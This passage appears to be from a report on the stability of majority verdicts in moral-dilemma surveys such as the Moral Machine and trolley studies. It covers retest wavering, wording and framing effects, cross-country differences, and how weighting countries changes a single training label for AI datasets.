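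When asked again, between 8% and 20% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, depending on the dilemma, averaging 14%. The average crossing covered 3.6 points, which is more than a small shift around the midpoint. The crossings were spread across the sample, with 54% of participants crossing on at least one dilemma, usually on only one or two.

Two results suggest that most of the changes came from wavering rather than lasting changes of mind. Answers that people changed after thinking the matter over should have lasted, but when 241 of the participants returned for a third round, 6% to 17% crossed the midpoint again, and those who had crossed before had about five times the odds of crossing as those who hadn't. Participants who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion also accounted for only about 19% of the crossings, though self-reports are imperfect evidence.

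The average of 14% and the 14% instability on contested kidney pairs measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted people whose answers differed between two occasions, while Boerstler and colleagues counted departures from a person's usual answer. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will, when asked twice, give two different answers about 24% of the time. If 14% of people change their answer between two rounds, and everyone wavers equally, then people depart from their usual answer only about 8% of the time.

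### Why the majority can survive

Individuals can be quite unstable without changing the majority verdict. Suppose a share p of a large population usually favours an option, and everybody departs from their usual answer with probability f, independently of one another. The share that a survey records is then

$$q = p(1-f) + (1-p)f$$

The first term is the option's usual supporters who stay with it, and the second is its usual opponents who switch to it. Rearranging gives

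$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

So instability multiplies the margin by 1 − 2f. With f = 0.14, the margin is multiplied by 0.72, and a 60–40 split appears as about 57–43. The majority shrinks but stays on the same side as long as people give their usual answer more than half the time.

People waver in every round, so a second survey would again find a split of about 57–43 rather than a smaller one. This wavering makes surveys somewhat understate how much people's usual answers agree.

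### When changed answers change the verdict

The formula describes the expected result in a large population. When the split is nearly even, a smaller margin makes a survey more likely to find the wrong majority by chance. Suppose 52% of a population usually favours an option and a survey questions 1,000 people at random. If everybody gives their usual answer, the survey has about a 10% chance of finding the opposite majority. With f = 0.14, the chance is about 18%.

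When people change their answers, the majority verdict is much more likely to flip in a small panel. The table shows how often a panel of five would reverse its usual majority verdict if its members changed their answers as often as people did on contested kidney pairs, and if they did so at a rate typical of clear pairs.

| Usual answers of the five | Chance of reversal if each departs 14% of the time | Chance of reversal if each departs 1% of the time |
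|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 28% | 3% |
| 4–1 | 8% | 0.06% |
| 5–0 | 2% | 0.001% |

People changing their verdicts when asked again is a minor concern for the short everyday cases in ETHICS, which were kept only if raters agreed on them, but a real concern for contested anecdotes in Scruples, which received only a handful of votes each.

Larger samples don't help if the changes mostly go one way. If 100 people usually split 60–40, and 12 of the 60 switch sides while only two of the 40 do, the vote is tied at 50–50. Fourteen people also changed their answers in the symmetric case, but there the majority kept a lead of about 14 points.

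A large enough majority survives even if all the changes go against it. In the least stable of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, 20% of participants crossed the midpoint and 8% moved onto it from one side. If all of them had left the majority, a majority of more than 78% would still have been above 50%.

Many influences on a person's answer should roughly cancel out because they affect different respondents on different days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, drink and a smelly rubbish bin near the computer, though the evidence for each is mixed. Influences that everybody shares, such as a week of alarming news or a fixed order of questions, are a bigger problem because they don't cancel out in this way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) found in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that framing can change the same person's judgements.

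Repeating the questions may also shift the judgments of a group as a whole. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants judged sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions and on average rated the sacrifices as less acceptable in the second. If individuals had wavered independently in both directions, their changes would normally have roughly cancelled out. The average can fall, however, without the majority changing sides.

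### Has anybody checked the majority itself?

Boerstler and colleagues say they measured the stability of individual participants' judgements, not of the aggregated judgements. They argue that because individual answers were unstable, it is hard to be certain that patient A was the dominant choice in the pair that split 52.9–47.1. The small sample is a bigger obstacle, because even if all 52 people had been perfectly consistent, the standard error would have been about seven percentage points, more than twice patient A's lead over an even split. Neither Keswani and colleagues nor Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report the majority separately for each session.

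*Stability of Stated Preferences* (Luyten and Kessels, 2023) is the closest test of whether a group's moral priorities stay the same over time. Luyten and Kessels asked people in Flanders to choose between vaccination programmes competing for public money, first in December 2019 and again during the first COVID-19 lockdown in April 2020. Among the 612 people who took part both times, most features of the programmes kept a similar weight. The exception was preventing deaths, which by the fitted weights counted for about 40% less in April than in December, relative to eradicating the disease.

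Luyten and Kessels had expected the opposite. They speculate that daily death tolls in the news had made people less sensitive to deaths from infectious disease. The change went in one direction, and a larger sample would not have removed it. Luyten and Kessels call the changes relatively small given the extreme circumstances. But they report weights and not the vote on each pair of vaccines, so it isn't clear how many majority verdicts changed, if any.

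Studies of health preferences come closer to testing whether a majority holds when people are asked again. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (2025), 220 people said on two occasions whether they would rather be dead or in the worst health state a questionnaire could describe. About 83% gave the same answer both times. Either 112 or 117 people chose death both times (the published counts differ slightly). Both counts are more than half the sample, so death was the majority answer on each occasion.

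Group results can stay steady even when many individuals change their answers. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, 57.9% of choices matched when respondents saw a question again, but the shares choosing the two services on offer fell by only 0.6% and 3.3%. *Stability of Willingness to Pay* reports that the average amount people would pay for dental care was stable over three years, although many individual amounts changed.

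These questions concern people's own health and care, and moral majorities might be steadier. Across five studies and 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes changed less over time the more people saw them as a matter of morality. But those were attitudes to topics, not verdicts on dilemmas that set one moral concern against another. Verdicts may also be less stable over longer periods. The kidney and sacrificial-dilemma studies cover days or weeks, while in *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* students' moral decisions in their first and final years of college correlated at only 0.53.

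A direct check would be easy, at least for sacrificial dilemmas, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong have published their data. Anyone could count how many participants fell on each side of the midpoint in each of the three rounds.

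## Does the majority hold when the dilemma or the question changes?

Most people can give the same verdict every time a dilemma is tested, yet that majority can disappear when researchers rewrite the dilemma. Researchers usually want to know about a kind of case, such as sacrificing one person to save several, but they have to ask about particular examples, like a trolley, a lifeboat, or a hospital with five dying patients. Their averages therefore depend on which examples they wrote as well as on who answered.

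### Why more voters do not help

Suppose researchers want the average approval rate for sacrificing one person to save several. They write m dilemmas of this kind, and n people judge each one, with different people for each dilemma. True approval varies across dilemmas with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{dilemma}}$, and individual answers vary within a dilemma with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{error}}$. The sampling variance of the average is then roughly

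$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dilemma}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{mn}$$

Adding voters shrinks the second term but not the first, which doesn't contain n. If approval has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across dilemmas, the standard error with four dilemmas is at least 5 points (10 divided by the square root of 4), however many people vote. The same formula applies to the average effect of a feature, such as an AMCE, if $\sigma_{\text{dilemma}}$ measures how much that effect varies across dilemmas.

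A yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of at most 50 points, which gives these standard errors:

| Dilemmas | Voters per dilemma | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 5.0 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 1.8 points |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.9 points |

Psychologists have the same problem with words, faces and any other material they show to participants. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that researchers need stimulus sampling, which means including several instances of a category, whenever the instances might differ. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show how the number of stimuli limits an experiment's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. In one common design, if the stimuli account for 30% of the variation in answers, the power to detect a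 medium-sized effect levels off at about 20% with eight stimuli and about 70% with 32, however many people take part. They mention one research field in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli.

Researchers who ignore this variation also report effects that aren't there. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), an earlier paper by the same three authors, used several well-known datasets to show that the resulting bias can be substantial.

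By this standard the Moral Machine does well. Judd and colleagues show that giving each participant different stimuli always yields more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones, if the number of answers per person is the same. When 30 people give 15 answers each, using different stimuli for each person covers 450 stimuli instead of 15. The Moral Machine's program comes close to this design, so its averages hardly depend on which crashes it generated. By contrast, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% figure for changed answers is based on six sacrificial acts.

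But the formula assumes that the dilemmas are a random sample of the kind of case the researchers care about. The Moral Machine's program can only produce crashes with two possible outcomes, where the deaths are certain, so it samples just one way of asking people about driverless cars. Contributors to the methods blog Data Colada point out that papers on this subject recommend dozens or even hundreds of stimuli but pay little attention to how researchers choose them.

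Making the stimuli more alike also raises statistical power, but the results then generalise to a narrower range of stimuli. Judd and colleagues give the example of researchers who edit facial hair out of photographs and can then no longer generalise to faces with beards. The agreement filter in ETHICS limits generalisation in a similar way.

Even when the average approval across dilemmas is known exactly, the majority can go the other way in a new dilemma. If approval is normally distributed across dilemmas, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, about one new dilemma in six will have a majority against the act. Sampling more dilemmas makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between dilemmas. To predict the exceptions, researchers have to find out what makes them different.

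### Switches and footbridges

The trolley problem is the classic example of a majority that changes with the dilemma. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In many surveys, about 90% of respondents would divert it. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people disapprove of pushing him, even though this also kills one person to save five.

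Further details can change the answer. Most respondents are willing to push the man on the bridge if he is the villain who put the five people in danger. People are much less willing to pull the switch if the person on the side track is a relative or romantic partner.

Researchers who asked only about switch dilemmas would have found an overwhelming majority for sacrificing one person to save five. They could have varied the vehicle, the town and the victims' names across hundreds of dilemmas, and the formula would have given a tiny standard error, but they would still have predicted the wrong majority verdict for the footbridge dilemma.

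People may still be judging well when their verdict changes. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a death as a foreseen side effect of saving others, but not to use a death as the means of saving them. The person on the side track dies as a side effect, while the man on the bridge has to be hit for the plan to work. If the doctrine is right, respondents have noticed a morally important difference. Some philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, reject the doctrine, and on their view the change of verdict needs another justification or is a mistake.

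Whether a changed verdict is a failure depends on what changed. A new fact about who dies, how or why may give people a good reason to judge differently, but reordering the questions or redescribing the same act does not. For example, someone who approves of a car that treats everyone equally but disapproves of a car that kills indiscriminately may have judged the same policy differently under two descriptions.

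Whether people's reasons are good matters a great deal to anyone who wants to act on a majority verdict, but not to a forecaster, who has to predict the effects of both the footbridge and the wording. If a majority depends on whether a villain tied the five people to the track, an engineer should find out whether one did, but there is no such fact to check about the case when the majority depends on which question came first.

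### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine made visitors choose who died. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice produced some of the preferences it measured, because visitors could not answer that a car should ignore a person's sex or age. They recruited roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain, and 2,352 people remained after attention checks. About half chose between two policies for driverless cars, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

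When respondents had to pick a side, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. These results can be consistent, because a person who thinks sex should be irrelevant still has to choose when the survey offers only two answers. People seem to break that tie in women's favour 87.7% of the time. The preference for women was weak in the Moral Machine, probably because the crashes usually differed in other ways and few people based their choice on sex.

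Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of Bigman and Gray's eight questions. The exception was whether to save more people or fewer. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, although the preference for the young is among the strongest in the Moral Machine. In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the structure of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other's also depended on age, sex and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first car.

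Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The votes might well show a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues disputed the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). The first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. The third could just as accurately have been to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

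Bigman and Gray tested a more neutral wording on 843 Americans. The third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half of the eight questions, the share choosing this option was 16 to 27 points lower than with the original wording. On one question the most common answer changed, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

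Awad and colleagues attribute the drop to the wording. But the respondents also changed, from British and American survey panels to workers on Mechanical Turk, so the wording may not explain all of the drop.

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who thought age should be irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have vanished from the averages. That is true, but ignoring age would have been hard, because the dilemmas that contrasted age gave visitors little to base a choice on except the car's course, the traffic signal and who was riding in the car.

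A third method gives more direct evidence. After their 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference, and set each anywhere between the two sides. The midpoint meant that neither side should count for more, though the page didn't describe it in words. Awad and colleagues report the settings of 585,531 visitors.

The table compares the three methods.

| Preference | Moral Machine choices | Most common answer when Bigman and Gray offered equality | Most common slider setting |
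|---|---|---|---|
| Saving more lives | Strong | Save more | Save more |
| Saving humans over pets | Strong | Not asked | Save humans |
| Saving the young | Strong | Treat equally | Save the young |
| Saving people who cross legally | Strong | Treat equally, but save the lawful in the reworded version | Save the lawful |
| Saving people of higher status | Present | Treat equally | Treat equally |
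| Saving women, the fit or pedestrians, or staying on course | Weak | Treat equally | Treat equally |

The sliders were also biased, because the website set each one to an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, so anyone who left a slider alone repeated the result of the forced-choice method. Almost all visitors moved at least one slider, but one particular slider was moved by only about a third of them. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, which is reassuring, though people often don't move far from a suggested starting point.

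The preference for saving more lives is the only one that held under all three methods. The preference for saving humans over pets held under both methods that tested it. The preferences for saving women, fit people and people of higher status seem to result from the forced choice, at least when treated as instructions for a car.

Age is the hard case because the preference is large when measured by two methods, but only a clear minority expresses it under the third. People may care about age when they picture a particular child and still not want a rule about it. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may be fragmented and inconsistent, with each method revealing a different part. If so, a larger survey won't show which preference is the real one. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system would use age in every crash that involved children or elderly people, based on millions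 of forced choices, even though most people might reject the use of age if given that option.

### Judging a machine or the people who program it

People may also judge the same act differently depending on who performs it. This matters for training AI because the verdicts in the training data are usually about what a human should do.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this on 1,002 American adults. In the dilemma, four miners are on a train with no brakes or steering and will die if it hits a wall. Diverting the train would save them but kill a miner on a side rail. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

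| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about alike, and the 5.6-point gap between them on the second question could easily be chance. They were less approving when the story involved the engineers. The clearest difference was between the robot and the engineers on what should be done, at 13.4 points (p = 0.001). The gap between the repairman and the engineers was about 8 points on each question, but it is less certain, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.058, right around the conventional threshold of 0.05.

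All eight majorities favour diverting the train, so no verdict changed. But an 8-point gap would turn a 55% majority for a human's act into a 47% minority for programming a machine to do it.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Some people may accept the act as a tragic exception but not as a rule that an engineer programs into a robot for every future case. Others may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. Participants also gave reasons for their answers in a sentence or two, and a language model sorted the reasons by theme. The objection that robots lack moral agency was the main theme in 7.6% of answers about the plain robot and 12.4% of answers about the robot described as programmed.

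Both explanations could justify judging the engineers more strictly, but they give less reason to do so for the robot described as programmed. Every repair robot has programmers, so participants could have worked out the information in the extra sentence themselves, yet the share who called the act permissible was 9 points lower when it was included. The difference looks more like an effect of emphasis than a response to a new fact.

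Chen and Xie used a single scenario, so even with more participants their study could not have shown how the gaps vary across dilemmas. They cite other research in which the gap between what people expect of humans and of machines depends on the case. In dilemmas where the victim's death is the means of saving others, more people thought a robot should sacrifice the victim than thought a human should. When something scarce had to be shared out, people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit.

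Approval of the repairman's act, at 71%, was also well below the 90% typical of the switch dilemma, although both involve diverting a vehicle from several people to one. The samples, questions and stories all differed, so it is hard to say which accounts for the gap. Using the switch dilemma's 90% to predict approval of the repairman's act would have given an estimate 19 points too high.

### Wording and order

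Chen and Xie asked two similar questions: whether the train should be diverted, and whether diverting it was permissible. Of the 1,002 participants, 132 (13%) answered yes to one and no to the other. Most of these, 89 people, said that the train should be diverted but that diverting it was impermissible. Chen and Xie think this may be a sensible response to a tragedy, in which the duty to save lives outweighs the rule against killing but doesn't cancel it. The answers could also come from people who read one of the questions carelessly.

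The overall majorities were 66.8% for "permissible" and 71.4% for "should", so the wording made little difference here. It could matter when researchers combine datasets such as ETHICS and the Moral Machine, because someone who prefers an outcome may still think it wrong to bring it about.

What people read earlier in a survey can also affect their later answers. At the end of the survey, Chen and Xie's participants rated how important purity (a concern with disgust and contamination) was for judging humans and for judging AI. The questions were the same for everyone. On average, participants rated purity as more important for judging AI, by 1.85 points among those who had read about the repairman and 1.33 among those who had read about the robot. This analysis was exploratory, and it concerns a general value, not a verdict on a dilemma. The Moral Machine's randomised dilemmas should even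 out such effects across visitors.

Such a shift reverses a majority verdict only if the majority is small enough. If new wording lowers approval by 9 points, as mentioning the engineers did, it can reverse a majority of up to 59%. A drop of 27 points, the largest that Awad and colleagues report between the two wordings of the equality option, can reverse a majority of up to 77%.

### From imagined choices to real ones

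Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining what they or someone else should do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students what looked like a real sacrificial dilemma. The students first rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One or two weeks later, each came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

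In all, 192 students made the real choice, and another 83 from the same pool only read about it and said whether they would press the button. The students who imagined the choice were twice as likely as those who faced it to spare the single mouse and let the five be shocked. Answers to the ten hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict who pressed the real button, but they predicted how quickly students decided and how much doubt and discomfort they reported.

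Bostyn suggested to the Association for Psychological Science that people may feel free to give the most socially acceptable answer when their answer has no consequences (*People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*). Students who had pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards.

The experiment drew four critical commentaries, which Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* The most damaging criticism concerns the claim that hypothetical judgements predict hypothetical choices but not real ones. Bostyn and colleagues had found a significant association in the group of 83 but not in the group of 192. Evans and Brandt pointed out that this doesn't show the groups differ, and they found no difference when they tested for one directly. Bostyn and Roets accept the point but reply that the study was too small for that test,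 with less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They calculate that, given the data, a weaker link in the real case is only about 1.5 times as credible as no difference.

The design also favored a stronger association for the imagined choice. The 83 students considered the choice about the mice after working through ten similar dilemmas, apparently in the same sitting, while the others had a week or more to forget their answers. Some of the difference may reflect a wish to be consistent.

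Results with mice may not apply to dilemmas about people. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) doubt that people treat trolley-type dilemmas about animals and humans alike. In their own experiments, participants made real choices about which children in Uganda would lose donated meals. Bostyn and Roets reply that those children were far away and were better off than if the experiment had never happened. In support of using mice, the British Psychological Society notes in *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour* that students' empathy for animals made no difference to the pattern of results. Suspicion of a trick doesn't seem to explain the results either, since Bostyn and Roets found the same pattern after excluding the most sceptical students.

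Colman and colleagues also argue that the experiment didn't answer its research question, because Bostyn and colleagues asked the students what they would do, or watched what they did, but never asked whether pressing the button was right. A person can think an act is right and be unable to do it, or do it and feel ashamed. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) go further and argue that hypothetical dilemmas would still be valuable even if they predicted no behaviour, partly because most people will never face such a choice but do judge those who have.

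For majority verdicts, the shift in the group matters more than whether one person's answers predict their later choice. Here the group moved towards protecting the larger number, so any majority for pressing the button would have held and grown.

A much smaller test with human victims had the opposite result. In 2017 Michael Stevens, who presents the YouTube series Vsauce, placed seven people one at a time in what they believed was a railway control room. They watched a recording of a train heading towards five workers, which they took for live footage, and could divert the train towards one worker. Five of the seven did nothing. If 90% of people would actually pull the switch, the same share as say so in surveys, at least five of seven would do nothing in fewer than one in 5,000 such tests. The result would be unremarkable if people split evenly. Some of the five may have frozen or assumed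 that someone else would step in, in which case their inaction is weak evidence of what they thought was right.

*Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) used human participants instead of mice, with shocks that were painful but medically safe. People's answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas predicted, to some extent, what they did in the experiment.

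## Does the majority hold in other countries and languages?

Two countries can differ in the size of the majority that favors an option, or in which option the majority favors. If 80% of people in one country and 60% in another would divert a trolley, the majority verdict is the same despite the 20-point gap. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the verdicts are opposite, though the gap is only 10 points. Researchers usually report whether countries differ significantly, but a significant difference doesn't necessarily mean that the majority verdicts differ.

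### Three groups of countries in the Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 Moral Machine respondents each. For each country, they calculated nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which measure preferences such as sparing the young. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar preferences into three clusters.

| Cluster | Members include | What stands out |
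|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Preferences for the young and for people of higher status lie between those of the other clusters |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preferences for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France, some territories with French ties | Much stronger preferences for the young and for people of higher status, strong preferences for women and fit people, and a much weaker preference for humans over pets |

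The clusters hardly differ in their preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people who cross legally.

These are differences in strength, and the published comparison makes it hard to tell whether any of them is also a reversal. Awad and colleagues plot the clusters as z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a country lies from the average country. This makes the nine preferences comparable, but the plot doesn't show which score would mean no preference. If countries preferred the young by 49 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, a country with a z-score of −2 would look extreme on the plot, but its people would still prefer the young by 33 points.

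A weak preference is more likely to reverse from one country to another. Awad and colleagues report that respondents preferred to spare women in "nearly all countries", but not all. The preference was stronger where women's health and survival were better relative to men's.

Even if every country leans the same way on every feature, countries can still reach opposite verdicts on a crash in which the features conflict. Take the additive utility model described earlier, and suppose that people in two countries value each life at 0.5. Being a child adds 0.8 in one country and 0.3 in the other. Both countries prefer to save children, and both prefer to save more people. Now the car must kill either one child or two elderly people:

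| | Score for the child | Score for the elderly pair | Share saving the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a strong preference for the young | 1.3 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Country with a weak preference for the young | 0.8 | 1.0 | 42% |

So the Eastern and Southern clusters could disagree about many crashes even if every preference runs in the same direction in both. To find out how many, researchers would have to fit a model to each country's votes and compare the majority choices the models predict.

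The differences between countries are probably not all random error, because they correlate with data that Awad and colleagues took from other sources. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of jaywalkers. People in more unequal countries distinguished more between executives and homeless people. The preference for saving more lives was stronger in individualistic cultures, and the preference for saving the young was weaker in collectivistic cultures, where respect for elders matters more. Countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to have preferences more like those of Americans (rank correlation 0.49).

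Translation doesn't seem to explain the clusters either. They reappeared when Awad and colleagues analyzed only the visitors who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions. Spain was also next to Portugal in the Western cluster, rather than grouped with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

### Who played the game

The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Because respondents chose to take part, those in any one country may be quite different from the rest of its population.

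About 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 10 percentage points. More importantly for majority verdicts, none reversed a preference. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

This limits what reweighting could change. In post-stratification, researchers give more weight to groups that are rarer in the sample than in the census population. If men and women lean the same way, correcting the sex ratio could change the size of the average preference but not its direction. Awad and colleagues cite their post-stratification analysis as a sign that the data are reliable.

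But reweighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers have measured. If the young men who play the Moral Machine think differently from young men who would never open it, giving the players less weight doesn't reveal what the non-players think. The comparison by characteristics also pools visitors from all over the world, so a split between, say, religious and secular people within one country could have gone unnoticed.

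### Three trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three dilemmas, so votes on the same case can be compared across countries. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, at least 200 from each country. Two of the dilemmas are the switch and footbridge cases. In the third, called Loop, the side track curves back towards the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person there and stops. As in the footbridge case, one person's death is the means of saving the five, but nobody has to push that person.

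| Dilemma | Average share choosing the sacrifice, across countries |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less willing in Loop, and least willing in Footbridge. This is the strongest evidence of a moral pattern that holds across countries. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, found two exceptions among 19 countries to the drop from Switch to Loop, but both were small differences in small samples.

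Countries can share the universal order and still differ in their majorities. Shares of 90%, 80% and 60% follow the same order as 60%, 50% and 30%, but give opposite verdicts on the footbridge. Because the average share for the footbridge is so close to one half, some countries almost certainly had a majority in favor and others a majority against. If no country had fallen below 50%, the amounts by which the 42 countries exceeded it could have added up to only about 42 percentage points, and five countries at 58% would account for nearly all of that. Awad and colleagues describe the variation between countries as substantial, and the difference between Loop and Footbridge varied more than the difference between Switch and Loop. With 200 respondents, though, a country's share has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a close result in a small sample doesn't establish which side has the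 majority.

The Switch majority is much safer. A country would have to fall 31 points below the average before its verdict changed.

The footbridge result also shows how much a majority depends on who answers. Most people in other surveys disapprove of pushing the man, but about half in this survey chose to push him. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who gave demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues cite research in which people born after 1990 were more accepting of such sacrifices than earlier generations. A sample with more older people might well have produced a majority against pushing in many more countries.

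People in China and Japan were much less willing to make the sacrifices than people in the United States. But willingness in the United States was among the highest in the West, and willingness in China and Japan was among the lowest in the East. Studies that compare only these countries therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West and are a poor basis for guessing the majority verdict elsewhere in Asia.

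A better predictor may be relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can replace old friends and partners with new ones. Across the 23 countries with data, its correlation with willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person look less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friendships are hard to replace. They add that this pressure could change what people say or what they believe. The correlation was strongest among the Asian countries, but only a few were included.

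Awad and colleagues think the universal order probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this. The order could also come from a norm that many cultures share, such as a taboo on attacking a bystander. A forecaster can use the order without knowing which explanation is right, but needs to know before extending it to isolated societies. The evidence from such societies is thin. According to *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua showed a weaker preference than Canadians for the choice that saves more lives.

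### Physical force and intention

Pushing the man off the footbridge involves both physical force and using his death as a means of saving others. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested these two factors separately in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, with 27,502 participants in 45 countries. They grouped the participants into the Moral Machine's three clusters. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable a sacrifice was, once in a trolley story and once in a similar story about a speedboat and people drowning.

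Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in every cluster. In the trolley story, it lowered ratings by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. These are small to medium effects (Cohen's d of 0.38, 0.51 and 0.29). Using the victim's death as a means also lowered acceptability in all three clusters.

The two factors did not always combine in the same way. In an earlier American study, physical force mattered more when the death was the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues measured the evidence for this interaction with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They required a factor above 10.

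| Cluster | Bayes factor for the interaction, trolley story | With participants who already knew such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 150 billion | Far above 10 |
| Southern | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Eastern | 0.6 | 2.9 |

This could mean that people in Eastern countries don't combine force and intention in the American way, or just that the sample was too small. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 participants per cluster in this test and ended up with 323 in the Eastern one. When they included the participants they had excluded, they found strong evidence for the interaction there too. In the speedboat story, the evidence was strong only in the Western cluster, with or without those participants. More people in the Eastern and Southern clusters found the stories confusing, and the speedboat story had been written for Americans.

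The sample was so small because the exclusion rules removed 81% of participants. More than half of the original participants were already familiar with such moral dilemmas. The effect of physical force didn't depend on these exclusions, so it is the study's most dependable result.

None of this shows which majorities change. Participants also made yes-or-no choices, but Bago and colleagues analysed only the ratings, as they had announced in advance. After exclusions, the main test of physical force had 1,569 participants, far too few to establish a majority in each of 45 countries.

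### What a single global label does

Someone who builds a training set usually needs one label per dilemma, and so has to combine the countries. Let $p_c$ be the share of people in country c who find an act acceptable, and $w_c$ the weight that country receives, with all the weights adding up to 1. The global share is

$$P = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

The pooled share is a weighted average of the national shares, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If every country is above 50%, the label is "acceptable" under any weights. The weights can change the label only if some countries are above 50% and others are below it, so it matters whether countries have opposite majorities or only majorities of different sizes.

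Here is an invented example with three countries.

| | Respondents | Population | Find the act acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80,000 | 50 million | 60% |
| Country B | 15,000 | 150 million | 45% |
| Country C | 5,000 | 300 million | 40% |
| Weighted by respondents | | | 57% |
| Weighted by population | | | 44% |

If every respondent counts equally, the label is "acceptable", which contradicts the majority in countries B and C, where 450 million of the 500 million people live. Weighting each country by its population changes the label to "unacceptable", which agrees with the majorities in B and C but contradicts the majority in country A. No choice of weights gives a label that matches the majority in all three countries.

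When researchers pool the votes, they weight each country by its number of respondents by default. In the Moral Machine, this would give the country with the most respondents more than 4,000 times the weight of the one with the fewest. The Commonsense Norm Bank is a more extreme case, because nearly all the workers behind most of its items were American, so other countries have hardly any weight.

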